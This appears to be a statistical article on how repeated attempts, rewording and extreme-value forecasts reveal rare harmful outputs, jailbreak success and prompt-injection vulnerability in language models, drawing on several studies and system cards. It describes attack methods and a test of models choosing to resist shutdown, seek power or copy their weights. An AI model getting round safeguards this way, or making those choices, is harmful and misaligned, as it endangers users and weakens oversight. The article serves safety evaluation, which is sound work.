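With the remora template and 16 votes, gpt-oss-20b fails 0.0254% of the time and Qwen fails 0.0614% of the time. Qwen's failure rate is 2.4 times as high, but the two rates are only 0.036 percentage points apart. The 99% confidence intervals extend less than 0.002 percentage points either way, so sampling error can't explain the difference.

An ordinary test of 1,000 problems would not reveal this difference. On average, gpt-oss-20b would fail 0.25 times and Qwen 0.61 times, and both would get a perfect score about 42% of the time. By the formula above, plain sampling needs about 53,000 problems per model, on which gpt-oss-20b would fail about 13 times and Qwen about 32 times. Each problem takes 16 answers, so each model would have to produce roughly 840,000 answers.

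The ratio also depends on how many votes the study uses and how it draws them. With four votes, Gemini failed more often than Qwen on this template (0.274% against 0.150%), but with eight it failed less often (0.072% against 0.090%). To save computation, Kim and colleagues drew the votes with replacement from a stored pool of answers to each problem. The pool held 40 answers for gpt-oss-20b and only 16 for Qwen. Sixteen votes drawn from a pool of 16 are about as noisy as eight fresh votes, while 16 drawn from a pool of 40 are about as noisy as 12. More noise generally means more failures here, so Qwen's smaller pool may explain part of the ratio of 2.4.

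Other templates in the same study show much larger ratios. With 16 votes, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.161% of problems about placing objects on trays, while Qwen failed on none of about 100,000. By the rule of three, Qwen's failure rate is below about 0.003%, so gpt-oss-20b failed at least 50 times as often, although their scores differ by only 0.16 percentage points. On the sugar-and-water template, Qwen failed more often. It failed on 0.020% of problems with 16 votes, at least seven times the rate of gpt-oss-20b, which had no failures in about 100,000 with only eight votes.

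Kim and colleagues didn't analyse clustering where there were too few failures, which excluded nine of the 27 combinations of model and template, as well as Qwen on the tray template at the higher numbers of votes. The models were most reliable in these cases, so the study can't establish whether failures still cluster when they are rarer. The lowest nonzero failure rate it measured was 0.017%, 17 times that of a model with 99.999% accuracy. Some scores were also far from perfect. Qwen failed on 7.2% of one template's problems even with 16 votes. All three models are small, and every task is school arithmetic. A larger model might have fewer triggers like 2/7, or triggers that involve several placeholders at once, which would be harder to find by adjusting each placeholder separately.

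### Getting it right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* tests much stronger models on a wider range of tasks, at higher failure rates. Its 544 prompts form 136 families of four close variants. One prompt, for example, shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. Each of 18 models answered every prompt six times. The benchmark uses these answers to estimate the probability that a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each prompt in a family four times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on this stricter measure.

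Gaps between models widen in the same way. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try (91.2% against 97.8%) and by 29.4 points when all 16 answers in a family had to be correct (63.0% against 92.4%). The ratio of Opus 5.5's failure rate to Astra's changed much less, from about 4.0 on a single try to 4.9 on whole families. Requiring 16 correct answers gives both models more chances to fail, so most of the wider gap comes from arithmetic rather than a new difference between them. Refusals also explain part of it. Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of these harmless requests, and counting refusals and cut-off answers as correct would raise its family score to 67.4%.

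If each answer had an independent chance of being right equal to the model's average accuracy, Astra would get about 70% of families right and Opus 5.5 about 23%. Both did much better because each model tended to fail repeatedly on the same prompts. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family scores came from prompts that a model failed on all six tries, and the rest from prompts it failed only sometimes.

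Models with similar averages can differ in how often they fail a prompt every time and how often they fail it only sometimes. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 97.3% on a single try, half a point below Astra. It was slightly more likely than Astra to solve a prompt at least once in four tries (98.4% against 97.9%), but less likely to solve it all four times (95.8% against 97.5%). Sol got 86.9% of families right, compared with Astra's 92.4%. Each family score has a margin of error of about five points, so this difference might be due to chance. Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6 Astra, which both scored 96.8% on a single try, also had similar family scores, 85.8% and 83.4%.

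These figures don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept a prompt only if at least one model in a test panel had failed it. However, 16 of the 18 models in the final comparison came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts. Human raters working without tools answered 90.8% of the original prompts correctly, but they didn't attempt the variants.

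Failures cluster as they did in the arithmetic study, but on individual prompts. Among the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had only one failed prompt, and the model answered the other three correctly on all six tries. Models from different companies often failed on the same prompt. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt. Together, the 18 models gave 78 wrong answers in 108 tries on that prompt and 11 in 324 tries on the other three.

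## What does repeating the same request reveal?

Six tries per prompt are enough to find questions that a model keeps getting wrong, but far too few to measure how often it complies with a request that it refuses 999 times in 1,000. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, researchers at New York University and Columbia University sent each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times to five small, safety-trained open models. The requests come from StrongREJECT, a public safety benchmark, and contain no jailbreaks. One asks how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details.

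The researchers also collected one "greedy" answer to each request, for which the model always picked the most likely next word instead of drawing one at random. A small language model trained for this benchmark graded every answer on a five-step scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted grades of 0.75 and above as harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
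|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (Meta) | 16.6% (52 requests) | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | 1.6% (5 requests) | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 1.6% (5 requests) | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 1.0% (3 requests) | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B (Allen Institute for AI) | 0.3% (1 request) | 17.9% |

The greedy test separates Llama-3.1-8B from Phi-4 by two requests. After 10,000 answers per request, the gap is 47 percentage points, or nearly 150 requests. (The published percentages are slightly off, since no whole number of requests out of 313 gives 74.0% or 99.5%.)

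Apart from the tie, the five models finish in the same order as in the greedy ranking, but this is only limited evidence that the greedy ranking predicts the later one. Llama-3.2-1B was clearly the worst from the beginning. The greedy ranking of the other four depends on counts of five, five, three and one, and two equally safe models would differ by as much as five to one about a fifth of the time. If those four counts had been assigned to the four models at random, they would have matched the later order one time in 12.

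In the one reversal of rank the paper reports, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 answers per request, and to more requests beyond that. A smaller test in the paper fits the early part of this pattern. With 100 answers to each of 100 requests, Qwen gave at least one harmful answer to 17 requests and Llama to 11, so a tester who stopped there would have picked Llama as the safer model.

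Part of the rise from 1.6% to 74.0% comes from switching from greedy decoding to random sampling, not from repeating the request. A model with a 30% chance of complying with a request when sampled can still refuse it every time under greedy decoding. For this reason, *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that deterministic tests systematically understate rare unsafe outputs. Two models with the same greedy score may therefore already differ in their average elicitation probability.

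The 10,000-answer column also doesn't distinguish requests the model complied with once from those it complied with 9,000 times. A request with no harmful answers in 10,000 could still produce one. By the rule of three, its elicitation probability is probably below 0.03%, but it may not be zero.

### Why equal first attempts diverge

Success at k attempts is the average, over all requests, of the chance that at least one of k independent attempts works:

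success at k = E[1 − (1 − p(x))^k]

For k = 1, this is the ordinary failure rate. For larger k, it also depends on how much the elicitation probability varies between requests.

Models A and B, which both have an average failure rate of 1%, are the two extremes. Model A always fails on the same 1% of requests, so after 100 attempts at each request it has still failed on only 1% of them. Model B has the same 1% chance of failing on every request, so after 100 attempts it has failed at least once on 63% of them. Every other distribution with the same average falls between these two, because each further attempt on a request adds less to the chance of a failure than the one before. Two models with the same first-attempt rate of 1% can therefore differ by at most a factor of 63 after 100 attempts.

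Real models lie between the extremes, and a convenient way to describe them is the Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, and its mean is α/(α + β). When α is small, many requests have probabilities close to zero. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give the exact result for this family:

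success at k = 1 − Γ(α + β)Γ(β + k) / [Γ(β)Γ(α + β + k)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For example, model E's elicitation probabilities could follow Beta(1, 99) and model F's could follow Beta(0.1, 9.9). Both distributions have a mean of 1%.

| Attempts per request | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9% | 7% |
| 100 | 50% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 37% |
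| 10,000 | 99% | 50% |

For model E, the share of requests that have produced no failure after k attempts is 99/(99 + k). After 100 attempts, that is 99/199, or just under half.

A typical request to model E has an elicitation probability of about 0.7%, so repeating it a hundred times has a good chance of producing at least one harmful answer. For model F, the typical probability is only about 0.006%, but about 2.4% of requests have a probability above 10%, compared with 0.003% for E. If people send a thousand different requests once each, both models give about ten harmful answers.

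Which model is more dangerous depends on who is asking. Someone who wants one particular answer and can try a thousand times will usually get it from E but usually not from F. Someone who knows which requests F often handles badly, and is willing to use any of them, may need only a few attempts with F.

### Power laws and forecasts

When a single request is repeated, the chance that no attempt succeeds shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. But Brown and colleagues, studying mathematics and coding problems, and Hughes and colleagues, studying jailbreaks, had found that, averaged over many problems or requests, this chance shrinks much more slowly, following a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained how both can be true.

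After k attempts, nearly all requests with an elicitation probability well above 1/k have succeeded at least once, and nearly all of those well below 1/k have not. The share that has never succeeded is therefore roughly the share with probabilities below 1/k. If the second share shrinks as a power of 1/k, so does the first. Schaeffer and colleagues prove this and, under mild conditions, the converse. If the share that has never succeeded follows a power law, the distribution of elicitation probabilities must have a power-law shape near zero. Requests with probabilities near zero are the hardest to break, at the opposite end of the distribution from the riskiest ones.

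For a Beta distribution, the exponent of the power law is α. Making ten times as many attempts reduces the share of requests that have not failed to about 10% of its previous value in model E, where α is 1, but only to about 79% in model F, where α is 0.1.

The evidence for this comes from data that Brown's and Hughes's groups had already collected on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts. Most of the models that Hughes and colleagues attacked, including versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini, followed a power law. Llama 3 8B failed faster than any power law because every harmful prompt worked on it within the permitted number of attempts, leaving no resistant prompts to slow the average.

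The power law depends on both the model and the set of requests. Adding requests that a model almost never grants would flatten its curve without changing the model. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws appear partly because benchmark designers choose problems with a range of difficulties, and partly because researchers pay more attention to results that form a neat pattern.

Feng and colleagues used the same idea to forecast success at 1,000 attempts from only 100. They combined three automated attacks, two models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges, which makes 12 combinations. For each one, they made 10,000 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests, so that they knew the right answer. They then pretended to have only 100 attempts per request, fitted a Beta distribution to the number of successes on each request, and calculated

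success at N ≈ 1 − (1 − success at n) × (n/N)^α

where n is the number of attempts already made and N is the number to forecast. Suppose that 80% of requests have given way after 100 attempts and that α is 0.5. The remaining 20% should shrink by a factor of √(100/1,000), or 0.32, by the thousandth attempt. That leaves about 6%, so the forecast is 94%.

The Beta forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which uses each request's observed success rate as its forecast, was off by 12.04 points because it assumes that a request that succeeded 100 times will always succeed. The largest Beta error was 6.05 points, for GPT-4.1-mini, where the forecast was 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%.

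These forecasts are good but reach only ten times beyond the data. They were also too low in nine of the 12 combinations, which is the wrong direction for a safety test, and too high in two. The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine combinations, was marginal in one and failed in two. Schaeffer and colleagues had needed a third parameter to fit their data well, because in most of their distributions the highest success rate for any request was no more than about 1% or 10%.

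Repeating the requests also changed which of two models was more vulnerable. With one attack and one judge, the fitted distributions imply that about 5% of first attempts succeed against Llama-3.1-8B and about 15% against GPT-4.1-mini. But after 1,000 attempts, the attack had worked on 97.6% of requests to Llama and 92.6% of requests to GPT-4.1-mini. With the second judge, the order didn't reverse, but the gap nearly disappeared. The rates were 3% for Llama and 13% for GPT-4.1-mini at the first attempt, and 88.0% and 88.6% after 1,000.

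The ranking of attacks can also change with repeated attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack was less successful than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A developer who tests only with the attack that works best at first may therefore overlook one that works better when repeated.

Testers who can make only a limited number of attempts don't need many per request if they have plenty of requests. When Feng and colleagues simulated a total of 10,000 attempts, the estimate of α was most precise with about 1,000 requests and ten attempts each. Most benchmarks of harmful requests are much smaller than that, so testers can use all their attempts only by making more per request.

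### Rewording the request

Repeating a request word for word measures the elicitation probability of that wording. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used Grok-3, a model from xAI, to write 25 rewordings of each of 313 requests, except for four that Grok-3 refused to reword. The rewordings were not meant to be more persuasive. The study then estimated the elicitation probability of each wording with importance sampling.

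The estimates often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability with Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million in the original wording and 28% in the most harmful of 25 rewordings. The estimate rose from about one in a million to 19% with Phi-4, and from 0.02% to 45% with Qwen2.5-7B.

These examples compare one original with the worst of 25 rewordings. Picking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates also favours those that happen to be too high. To check for this, the researchers sampled answers in the ordinary way, taking 100 per wording for 100 of the requests. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the worst rewording. It rose from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. So the rewordings that looked worst were much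 worse than the originals, though Phi-4 remained the safest of the three models.

Some rewordings also changed the request slightly. For example, a question about how to beat up a neighbour without getting caught became one about how to confront the neighbour and avoid detection. A model might reasonably answer the milder version more often, and the judge might grade the answer against that wording.

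A determined user can gain far more by rewording a request than by repeating it. With the xenophobia question and Llama-3.1-8B, trying the original wording 100 times would have about a 1 in 77,000 chance of succeeding at least once. Trying each of the 25 rewordings four times would have a 73% chance, even if 24 of them never worked.

### Results from developers' own tests

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. Some developers now publish red-teaming results broken down by number of attempts. Most of these results are for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email.

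Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a comparison by the security firm Gray Swan of how often attacks on different models succeed. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at 100. Rates for rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 reached 92%. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had had the same independent 4.7% chance, the success rate would have been 38% at ten attempts and 99% at 100. The actual rate at 100 attempts was much lower, so some targets must have been far harder to break than others.

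The next table gives more results from this system card and from Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before it acts.

| Test | Model | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks, 2026 (15 attempts) | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| Coding, 2025 (200 attempts) | Claude Opus 4.5, thinking | 0.3% | 10.0% |
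| | Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 17.7% | 70.0% |
| Computer use, 2025 (200 attempts) | Claude Opus 4.5, no thinking | 0.71% | 28.6% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 14.2% | 85.7% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no thinking | 28.4% | 85.7% |

With more attempts, most of these gaps widen in percentage points but not in ratio. GPT-5.6 Sol trails Opus 5 by 2.9 points at one attempt and by 18 points at 15 attempts, while the ratio between their rates falls from about 15 to 10. The ratio has to shrink eventually because no rate can exceed 100%.

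A defence that makes each attack less likely to work may still do little against someone who can keep trying. In the computer-use test, thinking halved Sonnet 4.5's failure rate at one attempt but made no difference at 200. Adding Anthropic's safeguards cut the first-attempt rate from 14.2% to 9.1% with thinking and from 28.4% to 18.9% without it, but at 200 attempts the rate was 92.9% with or without thinking, slightly higher than before the safeguards were added. All of the 200-attempt percentages in this test correspond to whole numbers out of 14, so the increase is probably a single scenario.

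The card for Opus 5 also reports the share of successful attempts separately from the share of scenarios with at least one success. In a coding test with 40 scenarios and 200 attempts on each, 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 with thinking succeeded. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, about 27 scenarios would have had at least one success, but only 13 did. With extra filters switched on, 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 with thinking and 0.18% against Opus 5, yet at least one attempt succeeded in five scenarios for Sonnet 5 and four for Opus 5. One scenario is too small a difference to rank the models, but Sonnet 5's twofold advantage per attempt did not appear in the scenario counts.

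The formula for success at k attempts fits these tests only loosely, because each attempt can use a different attack and the program that ran the coding attacks had practised on the same scenarios with earlier models. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on their target, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect.

Comparisons between companies need more caution. For the agent-task benchmark, Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards but tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include some. This would tend to make competitors' models look safer. But the attacks came from a red-teaming competition, which puts any model that the participants attacked directly at a disadvantage. Anthropic therefore warns against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro's result with the others. The benchmark also has only 28 scenarios,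 although it builds on an earlier competition. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models in that earlier competition.

Readers can't settle the matter by comparing the companies' own documents. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in spring 2026 and found that only Anthropic's included rates over repeated attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for prompt injection, though the company has since published more. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the GPT-5.6 card shows low failure rates for attacks directly through chat and higher rates for those through tools and outside content.

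Comparing one company's models over time is also difficult. Anthropic has retired the benchmark it used for Opus 4.5 because its newer models scored too high to tell apart.

### False alarms by the judge

A judge that makes mistakes has more chances to make one when there are more answers to grade. Suppose that a model never gives a harmful answer, and that the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. The chance of at least one false flag in 10,000 answers is

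1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

This perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of requests, close to Qwen2.5-7B's 63.9%. In the greedy test, which has one answer to each of the 313 requests, the same judge would raise only 0.03 false alarms on average. A judge error rate too small to matter in an ordinary test could therefore, in principle, produce the whole effect of repeating requests.

The differences between models limit how much false alarms can explain. The same judge graded all five models, and it flagged at least one answer on only 17.9% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B. Even if all of those flags were false, the judge wrongly flagged only about one in 50,000 of Olmo's answers. At that rate, false alarms would affect 17.9% of requests to any model, and real failures would still have to account for about 68% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B, 56% to Qwen2.5-7B and 11% to Phi-4.

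This calculation assumes that the judge is equally likely to misread an answer whatever the model or request, which may not be true. A model that discusses the topic before declining gives the judge more to misread than one that refuses in a single sentence. The judge may also be too strict about answers near the threshold. One answer from Llama-3.1-8B, graded 0.75, warned that fake passports are illegal and then listed what it called general steps for making one. Whether this is a dangerous failure depends on what the steps contained.

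Missed failures distort the results much less. If the judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless answers and overlooks a share m of harmful ones, a request with a small elicitation probability p appears to have a probability of about

(1 − m) × p + f

If a grader misses half of the harmful answers, the estimated probability of harm is halved. But if it wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers, a request with a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer looks about 11 times as risky as it is. More sampling can't correct this, because the false alarms increase along with the real failures.

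The choice of judge also matters when failures are common. In one of the combinations that Feng and colleagues tested, an attack on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 97.55% of requests after 1,000 attempts according to one judge and 87.99% according to the other. The share of requests that the model resisted was therefore about 2.5% or 12%, depending on the judge. A nearly fivefold difference between two models in this share could come entirely from using different judges.

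One remedy is to count a request as a failure only if it gets more than one flag. With a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, a harmless request has only a 0.4% chance of getting five or more flags in 10,000 answers. But the test then misses many requests with real but very low elicitation probabilities. Testing the judge itself takes a lot of human review. By the rule of three, showing that its false-alarm rate is below one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 answers that people have confirmed to be harmless, without a single false flag. Having people read the flagged answers is usually less work, because a request with only one or two flags has only one or two answers to check.

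## Can the worst failures be forecast from a small test?

Sending each test request thousands of times shows how a model handles those requests, but a deployed model will also receive riskier ones. The riskiest of a million queries is usually much riskier than the riskiest of a thousand. To estimate how much riskier without sending a million queries, a tester has to assume something about how risk is distributed beyond the tested queries. Engineers do the same when they use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values, to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

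### Three types of tail

Suppose that someone draws n independent values from a distribution, writes down the largest, and repeats this many times. The recorded maxima have a distribution of their own, which shifts and stretches as n grows. *On Tail Decay Rate Estimation of Loss Function Distributions* (2023) recounts that Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett identified in 1928 the only three forms that this distribution can approach after rescaling, and that Boris Gnedenko proved the result rigorously in 1943. One formula, for the probability that the rescaled maximum is below x, covers all three:

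G(x) = exp[−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)]

The number ξ is the tail index. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−x)). The table gives an example of each type and the median of its maximum for two sample sizes.

| Type | Tail index | Example | Largest of 1,000 values | Largest of a million values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | Zero | Exponential with mean 1 | 7.3 | 14.2 |
| Fréchet | Positive | Power law with exponent 3 and minimum 1 | 11 | 113 |
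| Weibull | Negative | Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.9993 | 0.9999993 |

Taking a thousand times as many values adds about 7 to the exponential maximum and multiplies the power-law maximum by 10. The uniform maximum just gets closer to its upper limit. (The Weibull distribution that engineers use for the lifetimes of parts is a different one. As *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026) points out, it has no upper limit and belongs to the Gumbel type.)

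The Gumbel type includes both the exponential and the Gaussian distributions, as *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* (2016) notes, although a Gaussian tail shrinks much faster. The theorem also describes only what happens as n grows without limit. According to *Tauberian Korevaar* (2022), Fisher and Tippett noticed that the maxima of Gaussian data approach the Gumbel form so slowly that a different approximation works better in practice. A test with a few hundred queries may therefore be far from the limit even if the theorem applies.

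Recording only the maximum of each sample wastes most of the data. In the 1970s, James Pickands, and separately Guus Balkema and Laurens de Haan, proved a companion result about all the values above a high threshold u. Under broad conditions, the amount by which these values exceed u approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(S > u + y, given that S > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

S is the quantity of interest (such as the severity of an output), σ sets the scale, and ξ is the same tail index as before. When ξ is zero, the right-hand side becomes exp(−y/σ), an exponential tail.

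Small differences in ξ greatly change the forecast far from the threshold. Suppose that 1% of severity scores exceed 10, and that σ is 2. If ξ is 0, about 67 scores in a million exceed 20. If ξ is 0.3, about 470 in a million do. If ξ is −0.3, none do, because no score can be higher than 16.7. An accurate forecast therefore requires an accurate estimate of ξ, and Zhou found such estimates fragile for language model outputs.

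One way to avoid estimating ξ is to choose a scale on which it should be zero. For example, if a quantity has a power-law tail, its logarithm has a Gumbel-type tail, where ξ = 0.

### Extending a straight line

Jones and colleagues took this approach with elicitation probabilities. They convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

With natural logarithms, a probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, 50% has a score of 0.37, and 99% has a score of 4.60. The score has no upper limit, although the probability can't exceed 1.

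They then assume that the scores have a tail of the Gumbel type. Far enough into such a tail, the logarithm of the survival function is approximately a straight line:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The reason for expecting a Gumbel distribution is an analogy with model training. When developers train a language model with more computing power, the logarithm of its average error falls along a roughly straight line against the logarithm of the computing power. Drawing more queries and keeping the riskiest is also a kind of search, so Jones and colleagues suggest that its results might improve in the same way. The analogy motivates this assumption but doesn't prove it, and the method depends on whether the line fits.

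The forecast has five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability of each of m test queries, from the model's own word probabilities or from repeated sampling.
2. Convert the probabilities into scores and take the ten highest.
3. Assign each of the ten a survival probability based on its rank. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score counts as one that about 1 query in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest as one that about 1 in 100 reaches.
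4. Fit a straight line to the ten scores and the logarithms of their survival probabilities.
5. Extend the line to the score that one query in n should reach, where n is the number of queries in deployment, and convert this score back into a probability.

In this example, models G and H both have an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000,000 at the edge of the riskiest 1% of queries. At the edge of the riskiest 0.1%, the probability is 1 in 10,000 for G and 1 in 100,000 for H. Extending a straight line through each model's two points gives the forecasts in the last two rows.

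| Share of queries | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 1% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| Riskiest 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| Riskiest 0.01% (forecast) | 0.22% | 0.007% |
| Riskiest 0.001% (forecast) | 1.7% | 0.03% |

G's probability rises from 10^−6 to 10^−4, so the exponent shrinks by a factor of 1.5. If the trend is a straight line, the exponent shrinks by that factor each time queries become ten times rarer. The next two exponents are −2.67 and −1.78, which gives a final probability of about 1.7%. H's exponent shrinks by a factor of 1.2 each time, from −6 to −5, −4.17 and −3.47. In a deployment of 100,000 queries, G's worst query should be about fifty times as risky as H's.

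No ordinary average would show this. If both lines continue indefinitely, the riskiest 1% of queries adds about 1.3 failures per million queries to G's average and 0.06 to H's. Both models would score above 99.999% on a test that counted this failure.

### What the line can forecast

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. One is the worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The table gives this risk for n = 100,000. It matters most when people can find a query that works and send it again.

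The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. For a threshold of 10%, G's line implies one such query in about 2.6 million, and H's implies one in about 670 billion. A fiftyfold gap in probability becomes a more than 200,000-fold gap in frequency because H's line rises so slowly that it reaches the threshold only at far rarer queries.

The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when n queries are each answered once. Counting only the riskiest 1% of queries, the chance of at least one failure in a million queries would be about 73% with G and 6% with H.

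The forecast of the worst-query risk would usually be slightly too low even if the line were exactly right. The line estimates the level that one query in n exceeds, and the worst of n random queries is above that level about 63% of the time (1 − 1/e).

### How accurate were the forecasts?

To check the method on deployments they could measure, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each topic, they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training write 100,000 queries designed to draw out the same piece of harmful information. They removed queries that contained the key word of the answer. They made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 of the remaining queries and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, which had not been trained as assistants.

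For most tests, the elicitation probability was the probability of one exact sentence, or of its key word given the words before it. A researcher can calculate either in a single pass through the model, without sampling any answers. This made the experiment practical, but it leaves out the many other sentences that could convey the same information.

The comparison method assumes that all the scores, not just the highest, follow a Gaussian distribution. Jones and colleagues call this method log-normal because, under this assumption, −log p has a log-normal distribution. The table gives the average factor by which each method's forecasts were off.

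| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk (from 1,000 queries) | 19 | 330 |

These factors are geometric means, calculated from the published errors in orders of magnitude. The log-normal method does worst on behaviour frequency because a forecast of the tail that is moderately too low puts the threshold at a far rarer query than the real one. The gap between G and H was much larger on that measure for the same reason.

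Of the straight-line forecasts of worst-query risk, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Among forecasts of the risk at 90,000 queries made from 900, the share was 86%. If the average miss of 47 times covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 2,500 on average.

Forecasts improve with more test queries. With 1,000 queries, forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of 16 to 29 on average, depending on the size of the deployment. The fiftyfold gap between G and H is not much larger than this, so a tester should be cautious about ranking two models on such a gap. It is unclear how much the errors would cancel if both models received the same test queries.

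The direction of an error also matters, because a forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is. The straight-line forecasts of worst-query risk were too low 34% of the time, and the log-normal forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, the researchers sampled at least 100 full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries per topic, and counted the answers that contained the key word anywhere. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with 3 for assuming that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the test. When the highest probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in deployment, the forecast was also above 50% three-quarters of the time. These probabilities were much higher than those of exact sentences, which left less room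 for errors by a large factor.

### Misaligned choices and a choice between attackers

Jones and colleagues also tested behaviour that users don't deliberately provoke. They generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales, medicine and education, then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under each one. Each question had one misaligned option, such as resisting a temporary shutdown. The 107 questions covered seeking power, avoiding shutdown, and copying the model's own weights or important information to an outside location. In this test, the elicitation probability is the probability that the model picks the misaligned option, and the worst query is the system prompt that makes that choice most likely.

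The straight-line forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. Forecasts are most useful for questions where no system prompt in the test had pushed the probability above 50%, but the advantage was smaller there, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18. The two methods did about equally well when the researchers combined the probabilities from ten questions at a time. The questions were artificial, and Jones and colleagues caution that a model's choice between two options may not match what it does in an open-ended task.

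The experiment closest to comparing two models involved automated red-teaming, where one model writes attacks on another. For a fixed budget, a tester can generate many queries with the cheap Claude 3.5 Haiku, or between a tenth and a hundredth as many with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose queries may be better. The right choice is the model that will produce the single most dangerous query. Across 223 combinations of budget, price and test size, the forecasts picked the right model 63% of the time, while always picking the same model would have been right at most 54% of the time. When the true risks differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

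That helps in deciding how to spend a budget, but it is a modest success rate for a gap of more than a hundredfold. The forecasts also required extrapolating by different amounts for the two attackers. A comparison of two target models on the same number of queries might be easier, but Jones and colleagues didn't report one.

These deployments were at most about a thousand times as large as the test. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean extending the line to a million times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues expect this to work because it needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But in their red-teaming experiment, the forecasts tended to be too high, and the error grew as they extrapolated further. Other researchers have since built on the idea. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used extreme-value theory to forecast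 risk on unseen queries, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes using its more precise probability estimates as inputs for such forecasts.

### Forecasts on real toxic prompts

In the misuse experiment, one model following one instruction wrote all the queries for each topic. Real users are more varied. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the straight-line method on 85,601 English prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They tested eleven open models with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, six from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and five from Google's Gemma 3 family. They defined the elicitation probability as the probability that the model's response began with an offensive word.

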